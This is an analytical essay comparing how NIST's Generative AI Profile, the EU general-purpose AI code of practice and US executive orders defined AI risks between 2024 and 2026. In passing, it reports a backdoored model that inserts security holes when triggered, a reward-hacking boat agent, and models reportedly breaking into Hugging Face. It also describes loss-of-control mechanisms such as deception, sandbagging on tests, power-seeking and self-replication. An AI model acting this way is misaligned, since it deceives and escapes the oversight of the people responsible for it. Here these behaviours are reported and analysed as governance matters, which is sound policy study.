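NIST also broadened the range of models the Profile covers. In April, "generative AI" generally meant generative dual-use foundation models. In July, it meant generative foundation models of any kind, most of which are less worrying. Both versions quote the order's definition of a dual-use model but leave out the part about serious threats, which lists evasion of human control.

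### Human-AI configuration

NIST's April definition of human-AI configuration included two frontier-risk concepts, "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems", among the possible results of pairing people with AI. The second phrase closely resembles the order's "deception or obfuscation", so NIST probably took it from there and not from a commenter. NIST removed both phrases from the July definition.

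NIST also shortened the explanation under the heading. The final version omits the April draft's statement that developers or users could accidentally misalign a system's goals or rewards, so that the model does not work as intended. It also omits a citation of an experiment in which a model kept giving deceptive outputs after standard safety training, and a suggestion that organisations consider how to reduce "risks of deception by GAI systems".

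The problems left under the heading are all human mistakes or weaknesses. People avoid a useful system, trust it too much, think of it as a person or become attached to it. The list no longer includes systems that pursue the wrong goal under any heading.

Two traces of the earlier wording remain. Deception now comes under confabulation, where NIST notes that a chatbot could falsely claim to be human and says the extent to which models can deceive people is an emerging area of study. An appendix sentence, identical in both versions, still mentions "misalignment between systems and users", apparently because nobody edited it.

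NIST explained the cut by saying that the final version covers only risks with an existing "empirical evidence base" and excludes "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". This is the ordinary explanation, and it is a reasonable one, because a hazard that nobody has observed gives a company little help in deciding what to test.

But it doesn't fit these deletions very well, because the experiment NIST had cited was on an existing model. Researchers at Anthropic trained the model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024, and safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A sceptic could fairly object that the researchers put the deception there on purpose, so the experiment did not show that it arises by itself. That objection does not apply to mis-specified goals, which engineers had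 been documenting for years. One program, for example, learned to drive a racing boat in circles to collect points and never finished the race.

A better explanation for why NIST deleted the two concepts may be that they were under the wrong heading. Misaligned goals are a property of a system, while "human-AI configuration" is about how people and systems work together. However, an editor who noticed this would have moved the concepts instead.

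NIST also knew of a scheme that included loss of control. In a footnote to the final version, it suggests sorting the twelve risks into malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks, categories it took partly from the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the UK government had published in May 2024. That report discusses loss of control under malfunctions, whereas NIST's list of malfunctions has confabulation, dangerous recommendations, privacy, bias and supplier problems. The omission therefore looks deliberate. NIST probably excluded loss of control as speculative, in line with the reasoning it described, and left out milder, better-documented versions of the problem along with it.

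It is unclear who made the decision, but the working group doesn't seem to have asked for it. In the April draft, NIST wrote that the group had identified the same risks through a "consensus-driven" process. The July version omits that statement and the term "consensus-driven".

### Weapons and the number of actions

Most of the Profile consists of numbered suggested actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. The law firm Hogan Lovells reported more than 400 actions in the draft, and Tech Policy Press (2024) reported more than 200 in the final version.

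| Suggested actions | April 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Govern (policies and responsibilities) | 122 | 58 |
| Map (context and possible impacts) | 79 | 39 |
| Measure (testing) | 191 | 72 |
| Manage (response) | 74 | 43 |
| Total | 466 | 212 |
| Of these, tagged for CBRN weapons | 16 | 31 |

The total number of actions fell by more than half, while the number with the weapons tag nearly doubled, raising their share of the list from about 3 percent to about 15 percent. NIST had asked commenters in April whether it could combine or condense actions, so it was already considering cuts before any comments arrived. Many of the deleted actions were near-duplicates about content provenance (tracking where AI-generated material came from).

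Several of the new actions on weapons are demanding. Before developing a highly capable model, a company should have a plan for testing it and a policy for responding to the results. It should involve national security professionals where a system may raise national security risks, and have a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable. It should also protect whistleblowers, but only those who report illegal conduct or a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety. Another new action is to evaluate "whether the model may misuse CBRN information or capabilities". Read literally, this describes misuse by the model itself, but it is more likely to be loose wording than a reference to misalignment.

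NIST's description of the danger became calmer even as the actions multiplied. In April 2024, it reported that testers had got GPT-4 to give general information on unconventional weapons, including possible targets and suppliers. In July, it left this out and emphasised research in which language models gave "minimal assistance" beyond a search engine. It sensibly limited that finding to models available at the time of the studies. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make such weapons.

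NIST also reworded its advice on when to stop developing or deploying an AI system. The 2023 framework's examples of unacceptable risk included cases where "catastrophic risks are present", a phrase several commenters had pushed for. The Profile changed this to "large-scale risks could occur". The new wording is broader because it covers risks that have not yet appeared, but it drops "catastrophic", the only word that referred specifically to extreme harm, and "large-scale" could also describe a spam campaign.

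### Who benefited from the Profile's edits

The other edits mostly reduce what the Profile asks of companies.

| Subject | April 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users about AI | "Disclose use of GAI to end users" | "Consider disclosing" it "in relevant contexts" |
| Outside checks | "independent audits or assessments" | "independent evaluations or assessments", in proportion to the risk |
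| Weapons information in training data | Policies to ensure that the data contains none | "reasonable measures" to look for it, and removal "where appropriate" |
| Copyright in training data | Verify that copyrighted material is gone | "appropriate diligence" to assess the risk |
| Shutting a system down | Verify that staff can pause or terminate it "quickly" | Protocols for deactivating it "when necessary" |

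Developers had an interest in all five changes, and one new phrase, "balancing the proprietary nature of training approaches", is hard to imagine coming from anyone else. This is evidence that NIST took developers' concerns into account, though it does not identify a particular company. Some of the softer wording is also more accurate, because no developer can guarantee that billions of web pages contain nothing about weapons. China's regulators had found a similar problem with their own accuracy rule a year earlier.

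Civil-rights concerns also influenced the text. The July definition of bias mentions discrimination, and the factors for grading a system's risk now include harm to "fundamental rights". One action has the tag "Civil Rights violations", which is not among the twelve risks. NIST may have used a different list of risks in an unpublished version and missed this tag when it changed back.

The draft had an extra tag, "Unknowns", on a few actions for finding risks that nobody had thought of. In July, an action on emergent risks stayed, but its tag changed from "Unknowns" to "Confabulation". This fits the rule about evidence but is strange, since the point of looking for emergent risks is that there is no evidence for them yet.

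The final version had something for people worried about weapons, bias or the cost of compliance, but nothing for those worried about misaligned systems. Misalignment was the hardest concept to turn into a test that an ordinary company could run, and that probably did more to keep it out than any opponent's comment.

### The misuse guidance

The AI Safety Institute published the first draft of its misuse guidance on the same day as the final Profile. Both were among the five products that NIST delivered under the order. The guidance covers harm that people do with a model, so it does not cover a model that escapes control by itself. NIST had excluded such risks from the Profile as speculative. Neither document therefore covered the third of the order's examples.

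The institute took comments until 9 September 2024 and issued a second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner 2024, later updated) reports that the second draft drew on feedback from more than 70 experts. The official notice, as reproduced by FR Tracker, attributes changes to the comments and mentions two new appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse, which match two of the three dangers in the order.

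The second draft gives more weight to marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and other models. Without this comparison, a developer could be blamed for information found in any library. The method's weakness is that the baseline rises as new models come out. If each new model made a weapons project 5 percent easier than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but after fifteen releases the project would be about twice as easy. And once one company has released a dangerous model that anyone can download, every later model of the same ability adds almost no marginal risk. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, would avoid both problems.

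Open-source advocates favoured this approach, but it did not come only from them. NIST had already compared language models with search engines in the April 2024 draft of the Profile, and in the final version it told companies to include unmeasured risks in their "marginal risks". Four days after the final version came out, another agency in the same department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, used marginal risk to argue against restricting open-weight models for the time being.

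Open-weight models are models whose parameters anyone can download. Much advice on misuse assumes that the developer runs the model on its own servers, where it can watch for suspicious requests and cut off a user. A developer that has published the weights can do neither, and other people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The second draft pays more attention to this situation and to the value of open models. The Profile had handled it less well. In July 2024, NIST added "including for open-source models" to an action on telling people that a system is being deactivated, although nobody can deactivate copies that other people have already downloaded.

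The second draft of NIST AI 800-1 is aimed at the "initial developer" but also offers guidance to others, according to TrustThink's summary, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) lists the expanded guidance for companies along the supply chain as an important refinement. This helps with open-weight models, because a cloud provider or a website that hosts models can sometimes act when the developer cannot. It also spreads responsibility more widely, as the accountability passage in NIST's first framework did.

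### What the commenters claimed

Two groups with opposed aims welcomed NIST's second draft. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and universities that promotes open-source AI, says NIST adopted many of the recommendations the Alliance made in September 2024. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for binding safety rules, noted several changes in line with its earlier feedback, such as more detail on timelines over a model's life.

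Both may be right, since they point to different changes. But each is reporting its own success, and an advocacy group has an incentive to tell supporters that the government listened. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if either had credited the other.

Industry groups had asked for more modest changes. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, wanted the institute to admit that misuse risk is hard to measure, give technical guidance where it could, and label the remaining practices "aspirational". It also objected that the first draft treated all dual-use models alike. The new appendices partly meet the request for technical guidance, and the attention to open models partly answers the objection.

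The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised the draft but asked it to distinguish predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. It also asked for a way to report misuse after release, and for guidance on systems of many interacting agents, where misuse could spread from one agent to the next. The separate appendices for biology and cyberattacks are consistent with the first request, but the order alone could have prompted them, and only their timing connects them to this comment.

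Many of the specialists commented on the second draft, so their comments cannot have influenced it. These specialists include the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights group (CDT, 2025), the Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank (*Comments on NIST AI 800-1*, 2025), and biosecurity researchers at Johns Hopkins (Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues, 2025, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*). Their letters would help test who shaped a third version, if there were one.

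### Present status

There is no sign of a third version. President Trump repealed the executive order on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out. The institute still kept the consultation open, and NIST (2025) updated its announcement on 4 February but kept the 15 March deadline. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation worldwide, lists the consultation as closed. TrustThink's catalogue still listed the document as a draft in September 2025. In a note added in March 2026, Werner called it an active initiative, but he dated that status to August 2025 and named no version later than the second draft.

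The Profile has lasted better because it was final before the order was revoked. Dhiman describes the Profile and the framework it extends as still current in mid-2026, with NIST revising the framework. Voluntary guidance like this can also gain legal weight. Colorado's first AI law let companies cite the framework as part of a defence in court, until the state replaced that law in 2026.

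## 2024–2026: the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

NIST's guidance on misuse has been a draft since January 2025. That winter, independent experts were writing an EU code of practice that covers many of the same models, and the European Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose AI models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds providers either way, and following the code is an accepted way to show compliance.

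In the safety chapter, the experts covered loss of control, misalignment and deception in far more detail than the EU's lawmakers had. Over successive drafts, they removed discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess.

### Thirteen experts and 1,000 participants

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, chaired the group on technical safeguards. About 1,000 participants could give feedback in plenary sessions and workshops, according to Euronews (2025). The chairs also met with EU governments and members of the European Parliament, and held separate workshops for model providers.

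The comment periods were short. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, published on 14 November 2024. In the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), the AI Office had them rate and comment on each measure separately. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) records 427 submissions before the first draft and 354 on it. Participants had four weeks, including Christmas, to comment on the second draft, published on 19 December, and sent 336 replies. They had 19 days for the third, published on 11 March 2025. The chairs were also short of time, and warned in December that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not got to them yet.

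The chairs explained many of their changes in boxes beside the text, which NIST had not done for its risk framework. These boxes are good evidence of why the text changed, but they rarely show who wanted a change because the chairs usually credit "some stakeholders" or "many respondents". The final version has no boxes, so it gives no reasons for the changes made between March and July 2025.

### The list of systemic risks

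The first draft listed six systemic risks, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). In the table, "compulsory" means that every signatory with a model in this category must treat the item as a systemic risk.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final, July 2025 |
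|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory, with accidents added | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory, under the old name | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory, as a separate item | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
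| Manipulation | Compulsory, including disinformation | Compulsory if large-scale and harmful | Compulsory, for harmful decisions | Compulsory, for behaviour or beliefs |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory if illegal | Optional | No longer named as a systemic risk; providers must screen for it |
| Privacy | Possible addition | Providers must consider it | Optional | Providers must screen for it |

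The December draft removed the separate heading for automated AI research and merged the topic into loss of control. The chairs probably did this because, as they explained in the same draft, a capability is not a risk in itself, and the ability to do research is a capability. But the merger leaves out a case that the old heading covered. Suppose a laboratory's models all obey its staff but speed up research so much that staff cannot test each new model properly. The final heading covers this only if it could lead to loss of control.

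The chairs narrowed the definition of manipulation and then widened it again. Their March draft borrowed language from the Act's ban on manipulative AI, so providers had to look for cases where manipulation led people to make harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made. A campaign that convinced millions of voters of a lie might not have counted unless the lie changed what they did. The final definition covers distortion of "human behaviour or beliefs" and mentions harm to democratic processes.

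The drafts downgraded discrimination more than any other risk, and the final version only partly reverses this. Providers must now draw on a list of examples when they look for further systemic risks, and the list includes non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. They then keep only the risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. Bias in a hiring tool will often not meet this definition, because the risk has to be specific to the most capable models and much weaker models are biased too.

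A risk to rights that qualifies as systemic can still get lighter treatment. Providers must define measurable risk levels for the four compulsory risks, but for any other risk they may choose different criteria if levels are unsuitable. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says in *EU's general purpose AI code* that the drafters "seesawed" on the meaning of systemic risk.

The Commission's public description gives fundamental rights more weight than the code does. In July 2026, it said that providers of the most advanced models must address cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). That wording suggests the four have equal standing, which they do not have in the code.

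### The definition of loss of control

In December 2024, the chairs put the word "deceive" in quotation marks, as though unsure that a model could do it. In March 2025, they removed the quotation marks and brought back the name "loss of control", which stakeholders had found clearer. The final text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

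The chairs add that this risk may arise from:

- misalignment with human intent or values
- a model's reasoning about itself
- self-replication or self-improvement
- deception
- resistance to changes in the model's goals
- power-seeking
- a model creating or improving other AI by itself.

The EU's experts made misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour part of a definition that companies have to apply, a year after NIST had removed both from its list of generative AI's risks. Their glossary defines deception and gives the example of a model that detects a test and underperforms on purpose. They used "systemic" in place of "catastrophic", the one common frontier-risk term they left out.

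The final definition is broader than the March definition, which covered only "autonomous" models and only cases that might lead to large-scale threats or other systemic risks. It also has no equivalent of the word "unintended" in the Act's recital, so it covers a developer that gives up control on purpose.

The "or" in the definition of loss of control is ambiguous. If a model ignores instructions but its developer can still shut it down, people have lost one of the three abilities and kept another. According to the code's recitals, the code should be interpreted in light of its purpose, which favours counting this case as loss of control. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, complains more broadly in *All Governances Papers* that the code, Californian law and some companies' policies all use the term without "an actionable, shared understanding" of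 it.

METR, which evaluates AI models, has written an example of a company policy that follows the code, the *Safety Security Framework* (2025). It copies the definition of loss of control almost word for word, so the definition is at least easy to adopt. Applying it takes much more work. A provider that signs has to:

1. Set risk levels for loss of control in advance. The levels must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be beyond anything the model has reached. For example, a company might choose the ability to copy itself to outside computers without help.
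2. Estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest level any of its models has reached so far.
3. Write scenarios for how people could lose control, and test the model with state-of-the-art methods that reduce the chance of it hiding its abilities.
4. Estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable.
5. Proceed only if it is. Otherwise the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.
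6. Protect against a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems, for instance by running it in an isolated environment. If its weights do get out, the company has five days from learning of the model's involvement to report it.

Under the code, the provider still defines the risk levels and decides what is acceptable, as it does under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The code improves on those rules by making the provider commit to its criteria before it sees the results and then justify its decision to the AI Office. A provider could still set a very high threshold for the lowest level of concern.

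The code also applies to models that a company is developing or using internally, which partly closes the Act's gap before release. But the AI Office may not know that such a model exists. In the March draft, the chairs asked signatories to consider notifying the Office when they put a highly capable model into significant internal use or used it solely to build another model. The final text omits this clause and instead requires a provider's report on a released model to describe how the company has used that model to develop others, and how it plans to use AI in further development over the next six months. That report could come too late if a company keeps its best model in-house.

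### The dispute over fundamental rights

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) explains why the chairs dropped discrimination from the list of risks. They had limited the list to risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They considered some of the deleted risks serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act and EU laws on data protection and digital platforms dealt with them better.

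Rights groups objected to the third draft at once. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) pointed out that Recital 110 of the Act lists harmful bias, discrimination and privacy harms among the risks that international approaches have identified. The chairs cite the same recital as a basis for their four compulsory risks, including loss of control. CDT also noted that the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads, counts privacy and environmental harm as systemic risks. CAIDP, a Washington group that had observed the Council of Europe's treaty talks and belonged to three of the working groups, complained that the draft had downgraded the assessment of risks to fundamental rights to "optional".

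The Financial Times reported in March 2025 that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, had written to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They thought it dangerous and undemocratic to use a code of practice to narrow a law that Parliament and the governments had agreed. In the second draft, published in December 2024, the AI Office had noted a related problem: "systemic risk" must mean the same for every provider, whether or not it signs the code. The AI Office suggested that the list of systemic risks might therefore belong in official guidelines, but the list stayed in the code.

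The chairs' argument based on the Act's definition is fairly strong, because a small, old model can discriminate as badly as a new one. But the same definition lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm, so lawmakers must have expected some harms to rights to qualify. Under the final text, providers look for such harms and then apply the Act's tests, which follows the definition better than the March draft did.

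Their argument that other laws cover these harms is weaker. The Act also bans manipulative AI, yet the chairs kept manipulation on the list and even referred to the Commission's guidelines on the ban. The other laws they cite mostly deal with personal data or with companies that run platforms. The December draft had explained that a model's developer might need to test for discrimination as well, because a biased model can pass its bias on to many products that other companies build on it. Testing the model once could cost less than testing hundreds of those products later.

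The argument has weakened further since the chairs wrote in March 2025. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were then due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The checks that the chairs expected further down the supply chain are therefore not yet compulsory. Signatories must consider discrimination when they look for further systemic risks, but they can conclude that it is not one.

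### Company objections and the charge of privileged access

Meta was the most hostile of the large companies. *Coded for Privileged Access* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2025) quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". In July, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said Meta would not sign because the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google did sign, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the code could slow approvals and expose trade secrets. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object.

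Hugging Face, which hosts open models, objected in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft made two of the "most problematic" categories of systemic risk permanent while reducing transparency requirements. It thought this combination would hurt smaller organisations, which depend on what large developers disclose.

Using interviews and lobby papers, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, and the German group LobbyControl reported in April 2025 that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules. By June, the two groups had taken concerns about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, and said that the Commission had not responded to them, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). On 30 June, Nemitz, who had long worked at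 the Commission, and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access as drafting ended.

Dawn reported in July that EU officials denied industry pressure had watered down the code. The providers' access was on record, since the second and third drafts both list workshops with them as a feature of the process. There was a reasonable case for the workshops, because the safety chapter binds only a few companies, and those companies know which tests are practical. But the drafts list no equivalent meetings for rights groups, and after the workshops began, the chairs made the changes that rights groups disliked most.

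The chairs' explanations in March show that companies influenced some of the text. For example, the chairs allowed a provider to reject an outside tester that would not protect its trade secrets, a concern only a provider would have. They also dropped the performance indicators that some stakeholders had read as compulsory. Other requests they granted placed more demands on companies, such as keeping records of serious incidents for 36 months instead of 12.

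The evidence that companies got discrimination removed is weaker. They had a motive, since leading developers already tested for weapons and cyber risks under their own safety policies, and a compulsory check for discrimination would have been a new burden. But the chairs had a legal reason to remove it, and several of them had spent years working on frontier risk. Loss of control, one of the hardest risks to test for, stayed on the list throughout. If companies had been choosing the risks, they might have removed that one too.

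### Outside testing and reports to the AI Office

The first draft of the code already included the chairs' proposal that outside experts test models before release, which the Act does not explicitly require. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes the draft as having signatories ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and other evaluators.

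| Subject | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | AI Office named as a possible tester | Testers of the provider's choice, from November 2025 | Testers of the provider's choice, with no later start date |
| What outsiders do | External risk assessment | Risk assessments, including model evaluations | Model evaluations |
| Publication of safety policies and model reports | Redacted versions | Only where needed to assess or reduce risk | Summaries, under the same condition |
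| Retaliation against whistleblowers | Separate commitment on protections | Separate promise not to retaliate | One example of a "healthy risk culture" |
| Records of serious incidents | 12 months | 36 months | Five years |

Companies seem to have argued that there were too few qualified testers, since the chairs referred to an immature "evaluator ecosystem". The chairs responded in March with a grace period until November 2025. Experts outside the process were more confident. In a survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 98 percent called independent audits before release technically feasible, and between 62 and 87 percent, depending on the type of risk, agreed that such audits would reduce the risk. The two views could both be right, since audits can be feasible even when few organisations are available to do them.

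The final text has two exceptions to outside testing. A provider can skip it if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed the process or was on the market before the code came out. A provider can also go ahead without outside testers if it has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the lack of outside testing as an added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This rule is sensible for a new field, although the provider both searches for testers and judges whether they are qualified.

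After release, providers must give outside researchers free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Providers must not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and they generally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

Reporting to the AI Office became somewhat looser in the final code. The March draft required a provider to submit its full model report by release day. The July text kept that deadline but allowed a delay of up to 15 business days if the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith. The provider must still send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must also finalise its general safety policy at least two weeks before release and give the Office access within five business days of doing so. The Office will therefore usually see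 the policy before release, but it may not receive the full model report until release day or up to three weeks later. The code does not require providers to wait for the Office's approval before release.

### Signatories, enforcement and review

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta and the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list, but the Act still applies to them if they offer general-purpose AI models in the EU.

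The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies the safety chapter affects. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk. In a statement published with the final text, they called it the best framework of its kind in the world, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or find another way to limit the duties to the most advanced models. Rules written for the strongest models would be excessive for a model two years behind them.

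The chairs also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people on 28 July 2026. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover Meta as well as the signatories.

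The first test of the code's incident-reporting rules came in July, just before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) reported Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, and his call for the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Under the code, OpenAI, a signatory, had five days to report a serious cyberattack after learning that its models were involved. It could have met that deadline and still published first, so Benifei's complaint does not show that it broke the code.

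The Commission has since opened complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on general-purpose models, along with a confidential one for whistleblowers. The chairs had asked for a whistleblower channel when they published the final text, because existing legal protections had gaps. 高's mid-August report mentions no fine or order against a model provider.

The Commission has not announced a review on its page about the code. The chairs had recommended a way to make emergency updates in rare cases and a review every two years, which would make the first due in July 2027. In March 2025, these recommendations were in an appendix to the draft, but by July they had moved to the chairs' separate, non-binding statement. For now, a taskforce set up by the signatories and chaired by the AI Office works on applying the code consistently. Companies therefore have a standing forum for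 discussing what "loss of control" requires of them, while the rights groups that objected to the list have to wait for a review.

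## 2025–2026: US terms changed by presidential direction

The US government changed its AI vocabulary mostly by instruction. President Trump or an official acting for him chose the words, and federal agencies adopted them. In the same period, the EU's experts received more than 1,000 written submissions while revising their code of practice.

| Date | Subject | Earlier wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
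| January 2025 | National AI policy | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | "global AI dominance" |
| March 2025 | NIST's agreement with research partners | "AI safety", "responsible AI", "AI fairness" | Reducing "ideological bias" |
| June 2025 | NIST's unit for testing models | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| July 2025 | NIST's risk framework | Passages on misinformation, diversity and climate change | None; NIST is to delete them |
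| July 2025 | Federal purchases of language models | No rule on a model's politics | "Unbiased AI Principles" |
| September 2026 | Executive branch documents | "Artificial Intelligence" | "Super Intelligence" |

### The 2023 order and its replacement

The order that Trump repealed on 20 January 2025 had eight guiding principles, the first of which was that AI "must be safe and secure". It directed agencies to consider, where feasible, the views of industry, academics, civil society and labour unions (Federal Register, 2023). The repeal also ended the official definition of a dual-use foundation model, which mentioned models that evade human control through deception.

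Three days after the repeal, Trump signed a replacement order. It makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and calls for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the repealed order, undo whatever conflicted with the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days.

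The review could cover NIST's Generative AI Profile and its draft guidance on misuse, because NIST wrote both under Biden's order. The AI Risk Management Framework was less exposed to it because Congress had commissioned the framework in 2020.

### "AI safety" at NIST

NIST's AI Safety Institute worked with a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits, each of which had signed a research agreement. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent the members a revised agreement. It no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members, and it asked them to prioritise reducing ideological bias "to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST had also cut the work on labelling AI-generated content and tracking its origin, a main theme of the Profile a year earlier.

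NIST's new wording follows Trump's January order almost phrase by phrase. The order gives "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" as the aims of US policy. This is unusually good evidence that the order led to the change, but it is less clear whether the White House asked for the edit or NIST's managers made it to avoid trouble.

The January order's complaint about ideological bias might explain why NIST dropped "AI fairness", but it doesn't obviously explain why it dropped "AI safety", which covers accidents such as battery explosions as well as offensive chatbot output. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Officials who see safety rules as a cover for censorship have a reason to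 avoid the word "safety" even where it refers to accidents, which may explain why NIST dropped the term.

The renamed center kept much of its work. Lutnick's department told it to test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden access in foreign AI systems. The word "demonstrable" resembles the test NIST applied to the Profile in 2024, when it left out risks it considered speculative. Both standards cover weapons risks but give a reason to exclude loss of control until someone has seen it happen.

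### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, after public comment. It recommends that NIST revise its risk management framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

The 2023 framework contains less of this material than the instruction implies. It recommends that organisations prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks, and that they assess the environmental impact of training models. But most of what NIST had written about false information is in the Profile, where "Information Integrity" and "Environmental Impacts" are two of the twelve risks. The instruction names only the framework, so NIST can comply with a few deletions if it reads the instruction literally, but it may have to remove two whole headings if it applies the instruction to the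 Profile too.

Fairness is harder to remove. It is one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and the 2020 law lists fairness and bias among the subjects that NIST must define. The White House can tell NIST how to write about bias, but dropping the subject would take an act of Congress.

The instruction also conflicted with a text the US had endorsed. In May 2024, the US and the other OECD governments added misinformation to the OECD's principles. Fourteen months later, the White House wanted the subject removed from the American framework.

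Frontier-risk concepts got more attention in the plan than at NIST. The White House acknowledged that developers don't fully understand how the most advanced systems work, and it recommended research on interpretability (how models work internally) and on ways to control AI systems. It also wanted the renamed center to test whether frontier models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. But it didn't tell NIST to add these concepts to the framework, where the only changes it requested were deletions.

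### "Unbiased AI Principles"

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order on the language models that federal agencies buy. The order made it US policy to promote "trustworthy AI", so the word "trustworthy" from Biden's "safe, secure, and trustworthy" remained in US policy after the repeal. To advance that policy, agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles.

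- Truth-seeking means that a model "shall be truthful" when a user asks for facts or analysis, must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality means that models are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

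The first principle has the same flaw as China's draft accuracy rule of April 2023, which Chinese regulators softened within three months to a duty to make an effort. Trump kept his wording but told the White House budget office to allow for technical limitations in its guidance for agencies, which it issued in December 2025.

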